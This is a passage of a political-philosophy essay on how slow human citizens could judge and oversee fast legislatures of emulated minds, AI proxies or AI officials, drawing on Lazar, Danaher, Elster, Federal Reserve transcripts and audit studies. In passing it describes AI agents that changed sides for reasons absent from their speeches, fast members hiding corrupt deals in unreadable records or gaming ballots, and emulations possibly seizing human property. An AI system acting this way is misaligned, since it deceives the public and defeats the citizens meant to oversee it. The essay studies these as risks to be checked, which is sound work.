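Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering how people grant authority. He imagines a town that secretly picks 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of their names. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some litter you didn't drop, but he can't prove that he is a constable. Lazar thinks the town has tried to give him authority and failed, because authority depends partly on people being able to tell who has it.

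Openness alone does not satisfy the third premise, because people may be unable to understand a system even when it hides nothing. *The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) separates this worry from the worry that a system hides what it does. Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse in which an algorithm puts each item wherever there is room. The workers know that the purpose is to save space, but they can't find anything without the computer's directions. Danaher fears that lawmaking could become similarly hard to follow, and he calls the result "algocracy", a system in which algorithms limit how far people can take part in public decisions or understand them. He thinks citizens must be able to scrutinise the factors behind a system's decisions, not just know its general purpose, though they need not be able to scrutinise every detail.

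Danaher is mainly concerned with software that finds patterns too complex for anyone to put into words. Emulated legislators would argue in ordinary sentences that a citizen could understand, but they would make more speeches than she could read. AI members might combine both problems, since the agents in the Korean experiments changed sides for reasons that did not appear in their speeches.

### How much must anyone follow?

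Citizens already can't follow the reasons for most laws. Few people could explain the capital rules for banks, or why a central bank's committee chose this month's interest rate. Warren and Gastil (2015), in *Can deliberative minipublics address the cognitive challenges of democratic citizenship?*, observe that even the most attentive citizens can't engage knowledgeably with most of the decisions that affect them. If legitimacy required every citizen to follow the reasons for every law, no large country would ever have had a legitimate government.

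Danaher answers that relying on experts is a compromise that people should overcome if they can, and that it gets worse as the gap in understanding widens. That is true, but a compromise may still be the best a large country can do. A better answer is to lower the standard. Lazar wants a "reasonably competent" citizen to be able to find out whether the right people are using power in the right way. It is often enough for officials to be able to explain the system as a whole when asked, and they don't have to explain every decision.

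He gives the example of Robodebt, an automated system that sent Australians demands to repay welfare benefits. It averaged people's incomes over time, which could make someone with irregular earnings appear to have claimed too much. A lawsuit exposed the rule. Critics didn't need to understand every line of the software to see that the government shouldn't have used that rule.

A fast body could meet this standard fairly well by publishing its rules, its members' names, the evidence it accepted and every vote. A citizen could check much of this in an evening and learn whether the body had followed its own procedure when, for example, it raised the pension age.

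But Lazar also wants to know why those who act in the public's name decide as they do. He distinguishes a justification, which shows that a decision was acceptable, from an explanation, which shows how and why it came about. The chamber could attach a ten-page justification to its pension law, which a citizen could read in about 20 minutes. But if the members had really raised the pension age to please a lobby, they would have had years of subjective time to think of a more acceptable reason, and someone would have to search the record to find the true one.

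Reading the chamber's whole debate would take one person 75 years. Its defenders might still say that citizens could follow its reasons in principle, since every word is public and in plain language, but a right that takes that long to use is worth very little. Letting anyone open the record at any page is worth more, because a member who took a bribe would risk discovery. But random pages would not show whether the arguments for a pension age of 69 ever answered the arguments against it.

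Opening the record may also just make citizens depend on experts instead. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that making algorithms transparent promises to empower the public but can leave it dependent on AI experts. Danaher has the same worry about expert review, which he thinks would replace algocracy with "epistocracy", rule by those who know most.

Some philosophers would accept opaque decisions as long as citizens could examine the reasons for introducing the system that makes them, and could appeal to people whose reasoning they could follow. This works better for officials than for legislatures. If a computer wrongly refuses someone a pension, that person can appeal, but people usually can't appeal against the pension age itself.

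In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads the government to violate people's rights or its obligations to them. If he is right, the third premise matters less than it seems, and a fast body could make up for some of its opacity by protecting those rights in other ways. But it is hard to protect people's right to contest a law without giving them some idea of why the legislature passed it.

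### Trusting without following

People often have good reason to trust a decision without following the reasons for it. Warren and Gastil suggest that citizens could use mini-publics, whose members are chosen at random, as "trusted information proxies". A voter with no time to study pensions could rely on 100 people much like her who had spent several weekends on the subject and had no political careers to protect. This would be a good use of her limited time, just as it is for a patient to trust a doctor.

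Lafont objects that this often means deferring blindly, which is deferring to someone without any reason to expect him to decide as you would if you had thought the matter through with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but a voter who trusts Oxfam on poverty relief because she shares its aims does not, even if she knows nothing about the subject. When a mini-public splits 60 to 40, however, there may be people with her values on both sides, and Lafont argues that she has no more reason to identify with the majority than with the minority.

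This objection is overstated, because the vote itself gives a citizen weak evidence of what she would have concluded. If the members are a fair sample of the public and 60 percent of them end up in favour, a citizen who knows nothing else should put her own chance of ending up in favour at about 60 percent. The objection is much stronger for a citizen who knows that her values are unusual, since she may learn very little from the majority's verdict about what she would have concluded.

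Whether a voter defers blindly, by Lafont's definition, depends on the kind of fast body. A voter who chose an emulated politician for her values would not defer blindly on the first day, but might after the politician's values had drifted for a few subjective centuries. A voter with an accurate AI proxy would not defer blindly either, even if she knew nothing about pensions, because she would have reason to expect it to decide as she would. Today's digital twins give her only a weak reason to expect this. She would have least reason to defer to an AI official whose values nobody had described to her.

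Even perfect proxies would not satisfy Lafont, because she thinks majorities owe an answer to the people they outvote. She compares them to a mother who is certain her son shouldn't text while driving but still owes him reasons that address his objections, so that he can come to agree. If 30 million proxies outvoted 20 million, the losing proxies would have heard the reasons, but the people they represent would not. Lawyers often treat telling a person's agent as telling the person, but that only settles who is responsible for a missed message and does not persuade the person who missed it.

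She argues that a referendum would not solve the problem either. People can freely choose to defer blindly, just as they could freely choose a dictator they could later dismiss, but in her view they would not be governing themselves in either case.

### Being right often enough

Other philosophers put more weight on whether a procedure tends to produce good decisions. Hélène Landemore argues that large and diverse groups are often better at solving political problems than small groups of experts. David Estlund thinks democratic laws have authority partly because democratic procedures do better than chance at reaching good decisions.

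Probably the best argument for accepting laws whose reasons one can't follow is that a fast legislature might well decide better than any parliament has. A theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet shows how a group can be right more often than its members. Suppose that each of 101 legislators has a 55 percent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and that their errors are independent. The majority is then right about 84 percent of the time. With 1,001 legislators, it is right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Members of a fast legislature, with subjective years to study each question, would presumably be right more often than human politicians.

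The theorem also implies that when members are more often wrong than right, a majority vote is less reliable than a single member. If each of the 101 members has a 45 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 16 percent of the time. Citizens would therefore need evidence that the members were better than chance and didn't all make the same mistakes.

Estlund denies that knowing better gives someone the right to rule. He thinks political power needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people can disagree about who knows best. Danaher's argument against algocracy builds on this view.

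Lazar considers a patient who must choose between a treatment that doctors can explain and one that works better for unknown reasons. The patient should take the second, but Lazar points out that trials can show it works, and that doctors usually want what their patients want. A pension age is much harder to test in a trial, because people disagree about what would count as success, and a trial can't measure whether the age is fair to both young taxpayers and tired manual workers.

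He also thinks good results can't fully replace understanding. He imagines someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and, by luck, does very well. She is less in charge of her life than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. A country that obeyed a fast body's excellent laws without understanding them would be in much the same position. This seems a real loss, although people facing a bank run might reasonably accept it.

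### What voters did with assemblies' proposals

The closest real test comes from places that asked voters to accept the conclusions of a citizens' assembly. British Columbia's assembly spent most of 2004 studying voting systems and recommended one in which voters rank candidates. Ontario's assembly recommended a mix of local members and party lists. Ireland's assembly discussed several topics, including the constitution's near-total ban on abortion.

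| Referendum | Assembly's verdict | Public vote in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2005 | 146 to 7 for the new system | 57.7% | Failed (needed 60%) |
| Ontario, 2007 | 94 to 8 for the new system | 37% | Failed |
| British Columbia, 2009 | Same proposal as in 2005 | 39% | Failed |
| Ireland, 2018 | 87% against keeping the ban unchanged | 66.4% | Passed |

The Canadian results also support Lafont's argument that members of a mini-public resemble the public when they arrive but not when they decide, because studying the question changes their views. In British Columbia, 95 percent of the members who voted backed the new system, compared with 58 percent of the public. In Ontario the gap was 55 percentage points.

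Many voters in British Columbia knew little about the proposed system. Surveys found that people who knew the assembly was made up of ordinary citizens were more likely to support its proposal. This looks like the kind of trust that Warren and Gastil describe, although people who had heard of the assembly may have differed from the rest in other ways. The trust doesn't seem to have lasted. Four years later the same proposal lost heavily, but by then voters had also seen a publicly funded campaign against it. Ontario's assembly was less well known, and many voters there had heard little about its proposal.

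Most Irish voters had heard of the assembly, but in an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three quarters said they had always known how they would vote. The assembly may have done more to persuade politicians to hold the referendum than to persuade the public. In 2024 Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments that grew out of a later assembly's work, after the government had changed the wording.

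Oregon tried giving voters a short account of other citizens' reasons. A panel of about two dozen randomly selected voters studied a ballot measure for several days, and the state printed the panel's one-page statement in the pamphlet it sent to every household. In 2010 the panel voted 21 to 3 against a measure to lengthen minimum sentences for certain repeat offenders. In an online experiment, about two thirds of people who had not seen the statement supported the measure, compared with about 40 percent of those who had read it. The measure still passed with 57 percent of the vote. Only about four in ten voters had heard of the panel by election day.

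This gives some support to the idea that a page of reasons could stand in for a long debate. But the statement also reported the panel's vote, so readers may have been swayed by how the 21 members voted rather than by their reasons. The voters were also relying on people like themselves, who had considered a single question at human speed. They might not trust emulated politicians or AI systems as much.

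### Should deliberation change the public too?

Lafont thinks that even a well-trusted assembly isn't enough, because deliberation should change citizens' views as well as decisions. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed letting a commission oversee criminal sentencing, so that politicians can't exploit public anger after a horrific crime. Lafont replies that politicians in most of Europe would struggle to bring back the death penalty however angry people were, because the public has firmly rejected it. In her view, a commission that reached the right answer by itself would leave the public as easy to manipulate as before.

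Some researchers apply a similar idea to AI. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue against automating parts of the democratic process that are valuable in themselves, and would rather use language models in informal public discussion. *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, favours AI that helps citizens deliberate without replacing their choices with a machine's judgment. It proposes judging such systems by how informed and representative the discussion becomes. A chamber of proxies could make excellent decisions and still fail this test, because the people it represented might not have discussed anything.

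A defender of fast lawmaking could reply that laws change minds too. Bans on smoking in pubs became more popular once people had lived with them, and a fast legislature's laws might also win people over by working well. But people could see for themselves what a smoking ban did. It would be harder for them to tell whether a law was working if its effects were slow to appear or mixed up with those of many other laws.

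Public discussion also takes calendar time. About 18 months passed between the Irish assembly's first weekend on abortion and the referendum, and people had argued about the subject for decades before that. In those 18 months, a chamber running at a thousand times human speed would live through 1,500 years and move on to many questions that the public had not begun to discuss.

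## What do assemblies that met behind closed doors show?

Until the 1770s Britain's House of Commons punished printers who reported its debates, and many assemblies since then have met in private. A fast body might publish its debates but produce more than anyone has time to read. Its members, like those of a closed assembly, would then speak without an audience that follows them, so closed assemblies offer the nearest human evidence of how a fast body might behave.

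### Philadelphia and Paris

In a 1791 essay, reprinted in the *Works of Jeremy Bentham*, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham advised France's new National Assembly to debate in public. He expected legislators to misbehave if nobody watched them. People with power are always tempted to abuse it, he argued, and public scrutiny is their most dependable reason to resist.

Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, argues that people who meet in private spend more time bargaining over their own interests, because they have less need to pretend that their proposals serve everybody. But when they do argue, they argue better, because they can admit that an opponent has persuaded them. In public they stick to their positions, try to outdo each other and speak to please the audience.

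Elster's main examples are two assemblies that wrote constitutions. The delegates who wrote the American one in Philadelphia in 1787 agreed at the outset to keep their debates secret. James Madison later explained that secrecy left them free to change their minds, because men who had committed themselves in public would have felt obliged to stay consistent. Elster finds some exceptionally fine reasoning in Madison's notes, along with some brutal bargaining. One delegate warned that the small states might look for a foreign ally. Another replied that if persuasion did not unite the country, the sword would, and he also mentioned the gallows.

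The French assembly of 1789 to 1791 met in public, and its speakers always appealed to the public interest. Many of them were also frightened, because radical members insisted on roll-call votes, which allowed people to circulate lists in Paris of those who had opposed radical measures. Elster thinks this fear did much to defeat proposals for a second chamber and an absolute royal veto. Publicity did not stop members from bargaining in private. In August 1789 three leading members offered the moderate Jean-Joseph Mounier both measures if he would make concessions, such as ending the king's right to dissolve the assembly. Mounier refused, and the assembly adopted neither measure.

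The comparison can't show how much of this was due to open doors, because the French assembly also had angry crowds and royal troops nearby. Elster concludes that Philadelphia had too little publicity and France had too much. He recommends closed committees followed by open debates of the whole assembly, and thinks Spain came closer to the right balance in 1978. The United States Congress worked similarly for most of its history, according to the Scholars Strategy Network. Its committees usually drafted bills in private, but each member's final vote went on record.

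In 2004 the political theorist Simone Chambers described how private reasoning can go wrong even when nobody is bargaining or corrupt, because people in a closed room can rely on shared assumptions that outsiders would reject. A committee of lawyers might agree that working until 69 is no great hardship, because no roofer is there to object. In public debate, by contrast, speakers who address everyone may offer only shallow slogans. Chambers's concern about private reasoning applies to a fast body, whose members might spend what they experience as centuries hearing objections only from each other.

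### The tapes at the Federal Reserve

The United States Federal Reserve accidentally came close to running an experiment on how a group's private discussions change when they become public. Its interest-rate committee, the Federal Open Market Committee, meets eight times a year. All 19 members join the discussion, though only 12 vote at any one time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the archives held full transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and then to publish new ones after a five-year delay.

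Greenspan had warned that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) tested whether members with careers to protect would voice less disagreement if outsiders could read what they said. They found that members became less likely to dissent from the chairman.

*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compares the four years before the change with the four years after it, and analyzes the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first part, members describe the state of the economy, usually from prepared notes. In the second, they respond to the chairman's proposal on interest rates. The table shows how the average member's contribution changed.

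| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Words | About 10% more (weak evidence) | 30% more |
| Separate statements | No clear change | 16% fewer |
| Questions | No clear change | 29% fewer |
| Numbers quoted | 53% more | 45% more |

Members gave longer speeches with more data, and they talked to each other less in the policy discussion. Some of this may have had other causes. After 1993 the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly, which could have removed short interjections, and the economy was also changing. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings, on the theory that newcomers have more of a reputation to make, so they should react more strongly to publicity.

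With publicity, newcomers discussing the economy brought more numbers and a wider range of topics than before, relative to veterans, which suggests that they had prepared harder. When discussing policy, they asked fewer questions, kept closer to the topics their colleagues raised and used less dissenting language. Bentham and Madison were both partly right, since publicity made people more hardworking and more timid.

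Hansen and colleagues think the gain was at least as large as the loss, because after the change newcomers had more influence on which topics their colleagues, particularly Greenspan, discussed. This is reasonable evidence that newcomers had more to contribute, but it does not show that the committee set better interest rates.

The published votes reveal little about such debates, because under Greenspan they were usually unanimous or nearly so, even when members had disagreed in discussion. University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes lasting disagreements among members, such as over how many jobs would be lost in bringing inflation down, and attributes the committee's public unity largely to the power of its chair. A fast body that published only its votes could also appear more united than it was.

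Central banks still disagree about how much to publish. The Bank of England decided to release transcripts of only part of its meetings after a 2014 review by Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor. Hays reports in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes* that Meade expects Warsh to seek more open argument inside the Fed's meetings.

### Legislators with an audience

Legislators have to judge evidence and make deals, and many people believe they can't make deals in public. IVN's *Is Open Government a Barrier to Legislative Action?* quotes an American Political Science Association report that says opponents come to understand each other's views in relatively private talks.

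Harden and Kirkland (2020), in *Does Transparency Inhibit Political Compromise?*, tested whether open meetings make compromise harder in American state legislatures. States passed laws requiring public bodies to meet in the open, but several legislatures later exempted themselves while leaving city councils and school boards bound by the rules. Harden and Kirkland compared legislatures before and after both kinds of change. Open meetings made almost no difference to whether budgets passed on time, how polarized the parties were or how many bills passed. The estimates were precise enough that the study probably did not miss a large effect.

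Publicity changed the Fed's committee but not these legislatures. One likely reason is that a transcript preserves every remark, while an open meeting only lets people attend. State legislators were also used to public attention and could still make deals in private.

Open meetings did little for citizens either. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Research shows government transparency benefits special interest groups, not citizenry*, which describes a later book by the same two researchers, policy followed public opinion equally closely whether meetings were open or closed. People in states with open meetings were more satisfied but slightly less likely to know which party controlled their state's lower house. Lobbyists benefited most. More groups registered to lobby in those states, and they gave more money to sitting politicians. Other differences between the states could explain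 these results, but a direct effect is plausible because lobbyists are paid to attend meetings and most citizens are not. Lobbyists' advantage would be much greater in a fast body, because a company with fast AI agents could follow the whole debate, which would move too quickly for most citizens.

In an experiment in Vietnam, the effect of publicity on legislators depended on how many people had internet access. Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012), in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, studied 463 members of the country's National Assembly and worked with a popular online newspaper to create web pages for 144 of them, chosen at random. The pages carried transcripts of the members' questions to ministers and performance scorecards. On average, members with pages behaved no differently from the rest. But in provinces where about 8 percent of people had internet subscriptions, then a high level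 for Vietnam, members with pages asked fewer questions and criticized ministers less.

Members with pages were also 10 percent less likely to be re-elected, mainly because party leaders did not renominate them or moved them to harder districts. Voters did not seem to react. In Uganda, by contrast, where members of parliament face competitive elections, a pilot study found that members who received public scorecards participated more in later sessions. Malesky and colleagues conclude that exposing politicians can backfire if voters have no real power to punish them.

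Anderson (2013), in *Sunshine works*, disputes their reading of the data. He points out that members with and without pages differed before the experiment. He also calculates that the same results imply a positive effect of publicity for more than 80 percent of members, though one too small to distinguish from chance. The finding about criticism therefore rests on a few highly connected provinces. The fall in re-election doesn't depend on comparing provinces, but pre-existing differences between members could have affected it too.

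If Malesky and colleagues are right, a published record mainly strengthens people who can both read it and punish the speaker. Ordinary voters could not quickly read the record of a fast body or punish its members. The body's leaders and the people who ran its computers could, so publishing a speech might hurt the member who gave it more than it helped her constituents.

### Publishing reasons or publishing everything

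An assembly can also keep its discussions private and explain its decisions afterwards. *Open Procedures and public legitimacy* (De Fine Licht and Naurin, 2010) uses Mansbridge's distinction between transparency in rationale, which means publishing the facts and reasons behind a decision, and transparency in process, which means showing how people reached it. Sweden's parliament mostly offers transparency in rationale. Parties usually settle the votes in private, then explain them to citizens in a public debate.

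Full transparency in process is hard to achieve because officials can move the real discussion elsewhere. When European ministers began to meet on camera, they held longer lunches beforehand. Sweden has had strong rights of access to official documents since the eighteenth century, and its officials learned to settle sensitive matters orally. A commission that investigated Sweden's secret Cold War cooperation with NATO had to go to London for some of the most important papers because the archives in Stockholm did not have them.

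Citizens may not need to see everything to accept a decision. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011), in *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, gave people descriptions of decisions made in schools and varied how much they learned about the process. People accepted the process more readily if they learned the reasoning behind a decision, and a careful explanation after a closed meeting was usually enough. Opening the whole meeting worked better only when it showed participants arguing rationally and respectfully.

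This is good news for a fast legislature, which could easily publish a clear explanation of every law. But these decisions were imaginary ones about schools, and readers had little reason to doubt the explanations, whereas a fast legislature's stated reasons might not be its real ones.

In *Transparency actually*, an experiment with 1,099 participants, de Fine Licht found that people who thought a decision had been transparent also considered it fairer and were more willing to accept it. Their impression of transparency came mostly from what outside sources told them, and the actual degree of openness had no direct effect on acceptance. A fast body that published 72 million words a day could therefore win more acceptance for its decisions by having a respected figure praise its openness, even if no one read the record.

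### Secret and unreadable

The effect of an unreadable record on members depends on who they think will read it. If they expected no human readers, they would gain most of what the Philadelphia delegates wanted. A member could change her mind without voters watching her back down. Crowds also could not intimidate her as they intimidated deputies in France. If the chamber ran at a thousand times human speed, a demonstration that took a day to organise would arrive almost three subjective years after the speech that provoked it.

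Members of a fast body would probably not feel as safe as they would behind closed doors, because a record that is too long to read is still easy to search. A rival could look up everything a member had ever said about pensioners and publish the worst sentence within minutes. The Fed's members became more cautious even though nobody outside would read their words for five years. Members of a fast body might be equally cautious, and citizens would still be unable to follow the whole debate.

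Searching would also catch indiscretion more easily than corruption. A blunt remark stands out, but two members could trade votes in careful language somewhere in the 8,000 hours of debate that such a chamber holds each day, and the deal would be hard to find in the published record even though they never met in private. Publishing a fast body's debates could therefore discourage honest members from speaking as freely as they would in private, and still do little to deter dishonest ones.

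A delay before publication might restore some frankness. At a thousand times human speed, members could have the Fed's five-year delay in their own subjective time while citizens waited only 44 hours. Citizens would lose very little if no law took effect until its record was published. But members might gain less from the delay than Fed officials do, because a Fed official may have left the committee by the time her words are published, while a fast member could have thousands of subjective years still to serve.

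Elster's mix of private committees and public debates would also suit a fast body, because members could negotiate in private at full speed, then slow down to human speed for a three-hour public debate before the final vote. As in Sweden, everything might already be settled by then, but anyone could watch the losing side explain its objections. Each law would take longer to pass, and there would be time for only a few such debates a day.

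The secrecy in Philadelphia also had limits that a fast body would lack. The convention lasted less than four months and could only propose a constitution. The states then debated the text publicly for nine months before enough of them ratified it to bring it into force. At a thousand times human speed, the delegates could have finished in under three hours, and the states could still have taken nine months to debate the result. That seems a good use of a fast body, since citizens would have plenty of time to judge the one document it produced. A permanent legislature could hardly wait nine months over every ordinary law.

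Secrecy can also end, as it did when Madison's notes appeared in 1840. Anyone with a few weeks can now read them and judge how the delegates behaved. A fast body's record would be too long for people to read even if it were published, and the unread portion would grow every day.

The philosopher Brian Kogelmann defends closed deliberation in *Secret Government* (2021), but only with specific forms of accountability to outsiders and a particular way of selecting members. A country could select the members of a fast body however it liked, but the body's speed would make accountability to outsiders much harder to arrange, just as it would prevent citizens from following the debates.

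The delegates in Philadelphia also expected to go home and live under what they had written. When one of them proposed limiting the number of new western states, Roger Sherman replied that their children and grandchildren might well live there. George Mason similarly argued that some of the delegates' descendants would be poor, however rich the delegates were, so even selfish men had reason to protect the poor.

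They would have less force for an emulated legislator who never aged and never left the chamber. Raising the pension age to 69 would not affect her directly. She might still care about any children from her human life, but by the time they reached 69 she could have lived through tens of thousands of subjective years without them. She would have a personal interest in laws about emulations, but it might conflict with the interests of human voters. An AI proxy would not live under the law as its owner would, and an AI official might have no personal stake in it.

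A country could try to recreate this safeguard by requiring emulated members to retire to life at human speed, on an ordinary income and under the laws they had passed. The French assembly that wrote the 1791 constitution did something similar when it barred its own members from the first ordinary legislature, so that they would not design it for their own benefit. The rule would work best with short terms, because a member with 2,000 subjective years left in office might care very little about her retirement.

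## How could slow citizens check a fast body?

A member who expects to retire under her own laws may legislate more carefully, but citizens will also want ways to stop her when she doesn't. They can make the chamber wait for them, which gives up some of the speed it was built for, or use a monitor that runs faster than they do, which they would also have to trust.

### Giving citizens the last word

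The simplest rule is that nothing becomes law until humans approve it, as in Helm-Burger's sketch of a congress of AI agents. A second chamber of elected humans could give that approval.

Suppose a human legislature takes two years to pass a law, and a public vote takes three months, including the campaign. If the fast body's laws needed a public vote, it would be at most eight times as fast, even if drafting took no time. It could put many laws on one ballot, so the tighter limit is how much voters can read. If its laws were as long as the EU's recent financial ones, a citizen who spent an hour a week on them could read 33 a year. The 116th United States Congress passed about 172 a year, though many of those were short. Voting on packages of laws would save time, but the fast body could then hide an unpopular clause in a popular package.

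A final vote also gives voters less control than it seems to, because the chamber decides what goes on the ballot. Suppose the pension age is 65, the typical voter wants 67, and the chamber wants 70. If an age two years too high bothers the voter as much as one two years too low, she will accept anything up to 69 rather than stay at 65. A chamber that proposes 69 therefore gets most of what it wants. Human legislatures can do this too, but a fast one could spend subjective years working out exactly how much voters would accept. Citizens could limit this power by putting rival proposals on the same ballot, since 67 would beat 69.

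Voters could decide only on basic laws, such as the constitution, the election rules and the chamber's speed, so most lawmaking would stay fast. But the chamber might classify an important law as an ordinary one, or make a large change in small steps. For example, it could raise the pension age from 65 to 69 through 208 laws that each added a week.

Another option is to hold a vote only when enough people ask for one. Opponents of a new federal law in Switzerland can force a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days. This spares voters from deciding on laws that nobody minds. But 100 days would last 274 subjective years for a chamber running at a thousand times human speed. If no law took effect until then, the chamber could never respond quickly to anything. Voters might strike down a law that took effect immediately after hundreds of others had come to depend on it. People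 also have to notice a bad law before they can petition against it, and lobbyists with fast AI agents would usually notice first.

A human second chamber could read far more laws than voters can. If each of its 300 members read one law per working day, and every law needed ten readers, it could get through 30 laws a day. But if it sat for as many hours as the Bundestag does, it could hold only 145 to 176 three-hour debates a year. It could pass most laws on the advice of their ten readers and debate only the doubtful ones, but it might then overlook the combined effect of several laws that each looked harmless.

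### Pauses, expiry dates and caps

Citizens could also control when the chamber runs. If it ran for one hour a day at *s* = 1,000, its members would live through about 42 subjective days per calendar day. A body that ran continuously at 42 times human speed would do the same amount of work, but its members would live through up to 40 days during the 23 hours when the first chamber was paused. An objection that a citizen sent during the pause would reach the first chamber's members before they had lived another minute. The pause would also give people time to read the debate. An hour's debate would come to 3 million words, which about 208 people could read in an hour if they divided it among themselves.

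Less running time also means fewer chances for something to go badly wrong. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that even if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing humans' property, the risk would be around 40 percent per human year. Hanson replied that he had never meant to be as reassuring as Caplan thought. By the same arithmetic, emulations that ran for only a tenth of the year would pose a yearly risk of about 5 percent.

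While the chamber is paused, the rest of the world may keep running. To a company or a hostile army running a thousand times faster than humans, a 23-hour pause would last more than two and a half subjective years. The chamber would need some way to restart in an emergency, and anyone who wanted it to run all the time would have a reason to declare emergencies. Requiring a human official to approve each restart would make this harder, but if the official took ten minutes to decide, an army running at that speed would gain a subjective week.

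Laws that expire unless renewed also help slow citizens, because a law disappears if they do nothing. The expiry date has to be in calendar time, since a law that lasted five subjective years would expire after 44 hours. Humans also have to approve the renewals, because a fast chamber could renew all its past laws in a few hours. The renewals would build up, and approving them would probably become a formality. If 100 laws passed each year, each lasted five years and humans renewed them all, 100 renewals would fall due in the sixth year and 400 in the twenty-first.

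A cap on the number of laws per month would slow the chamber less. With a limit of ten, a chamber running at a thousand times human speed would have about eight subjective years to spend on each law. A citizen could read all ten in half an hour a day. The chamber could still pass an emergency law within an hour if it had kept part of its quota in reserve.

Members would be tempted to get around the cap by packing many measures into one long law, or by passing a short law that let officials fill in the details. A page limit that also counted officials' rules would be harder to evade. Repeals would have to be exempt, or the chamber might keep a bad law to save its quota for a new one.

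### Reading a random sample

Citizens could leave the chamber running and read a small part of what it produced. At *s* = 1,000, a day's record divides into 5,000 readings of one hour each. Suppose that 1 percent of these show misconduct, that citizens pick 299 at random, and that readers always recognise misconduct when they see it. Then

chance of catching some = 1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 95%

If only one of the 5,000 readings shows misconduct, the chance of finding it falls to 299/5,000, or about 6 percent. Citizens would have to check 4,750 of the readings to raise that chance back to 95 percent.

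Citizens could easily share the work. If a country of 50 million adults called up 299 readers a day through a form of jury service, each person would serve for an hour about once every 458 years. Reading the entire record would take an hour from each person every 27 years.

Sampling catches habits more reliably than single acts. If a member took one bribe per calendar day, and each appeared in a different reading, readers would have a 95 percent chance of catching her within seven weeks. By then, she would have been taking bribes for 134 subjective years. Deals that members spread across the record are much harder to find. If a promise and the vote given in return appear in different readings, the chance that the sample includes both is about 0.36 percent. Auditors could reduce this problem by randomly sampling laws instead of hours, then reading everything members said about each law.

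Members must not know in advance which parts people will read. American election officials handle a similar problem by rolling dice to choose which ballots to check. Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) describes a public meeting at which 20 ten-sided dice produced a 20-digit number, which a computer program then used to select the ballots. Counties had finished counting three days earlier, so nobody could take extra care over those ballots. Homan's *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election* (2026) reports that in Georgia, twenty people each roll one die.

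The Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024) cap the risk limit at 5 percent for statewide contests when the audit compares ballots with the machines' records. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result. The audits began in 2017 and have never found a discrepancy caused by a faulty voting system, according to the Colorado Department of State (2025).

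A legislature is harder to audit than an election because two honest readers may disagree about whether a compromise was corrupt, whereas a machine either counted a ballot correctly or didn't. Checking a sample of the legislature's record is also useless if whoever runs the computers can alter the record before anyone reads it.

Evidence from Brazil suggests that random audits deter some misconduct, but not much. The federal government audits how randomly chosen municipalities spend federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent and made later legal action 20 percent more likely. In an earlier version of the study, they attributed most of the reduction to fear of consequences other than losing an election. This is encouraging for citizens trying to check a fast body, because its members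 might worry about prosecution even if the next election were thousands of subjective years away.

The audits did less to change the behaviour of civil servants. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, found that in the short run only management practices improved, and only in very corrupt municipalities. Auditors spend two weeks in each place, which would feel like 38 years to a member running a thousand times faster than the auditors.

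### Sending a copy to listen

Hanson describes a way for someone to learn whether she would agree with a decision without learning the reasons for it. Two emulations each put a short-lived copy of themselves into a sealed computer, the "safe". One copy tells the other what it knows, and the safe outputs only a yes or no. He expects police to do something similar, with copies that read private information and report only the crimes they find.

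A citizen could check a legislature by using a safe, in which a copy of her would follow the debate at the chamber's speed and return "agree" or "disagree". If the chamber wanted to raise the pension age to 69, she would learn within hours whether she would have supported the change after hearing every argument. Only emulated citizens and humans who could survive being scanned could do this. Everyone else would have to send an AI proxy, and today's digital twins are poor at predicting what their owners think.

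The cost depends on how much the copy follows. A subjective month should cost about the same at any speed, so an emulated citizen would pay about as much for a copy to follow a month-long debate as for a month of her own life at human speed. Following everything in a chamber that runs at a thousand times human speed would cost a thousand times as much as she normally pays to run, which only the rich could afford.

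*Rapid fire governance* proposes that the state guarantee every citizen an equal amount of computing power, which nobody could sell or give away. If this were enough to run one mind at human speed, a citizen could use it to follow a thousandth of what the chamber did. Sending copies of 1,000 randomly chosen citizens instead would take less computing power. Their views would show what share of all citizens would agree with the chamber, to within about 3 percentage points, and running them would take ten times as much computing power as running a 100-member chamber.

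Returning only one bit makes sense when the debate involves military secrets. It also protects the citizen when the debate is public, though it seems wasteful then because the copy could write a page of reasons instead. If members had won her copy over with a clever but dishonest argument, the copy could use that page to pass the argument on to her.

A copy may also stop being a fair witness, because after a subjective year among legislators she would have begun to think more like them. A worse danger is that somebody runs the safe repeatedly and reports only the answer they like. If a copy has a 10 percent chance of agreeing each time, someone who runs the safe 22 times has a 90 percent chance of getting at least one "agree". To prevent this, an organisation independent of the chamber would have to run the safe and publish every result.

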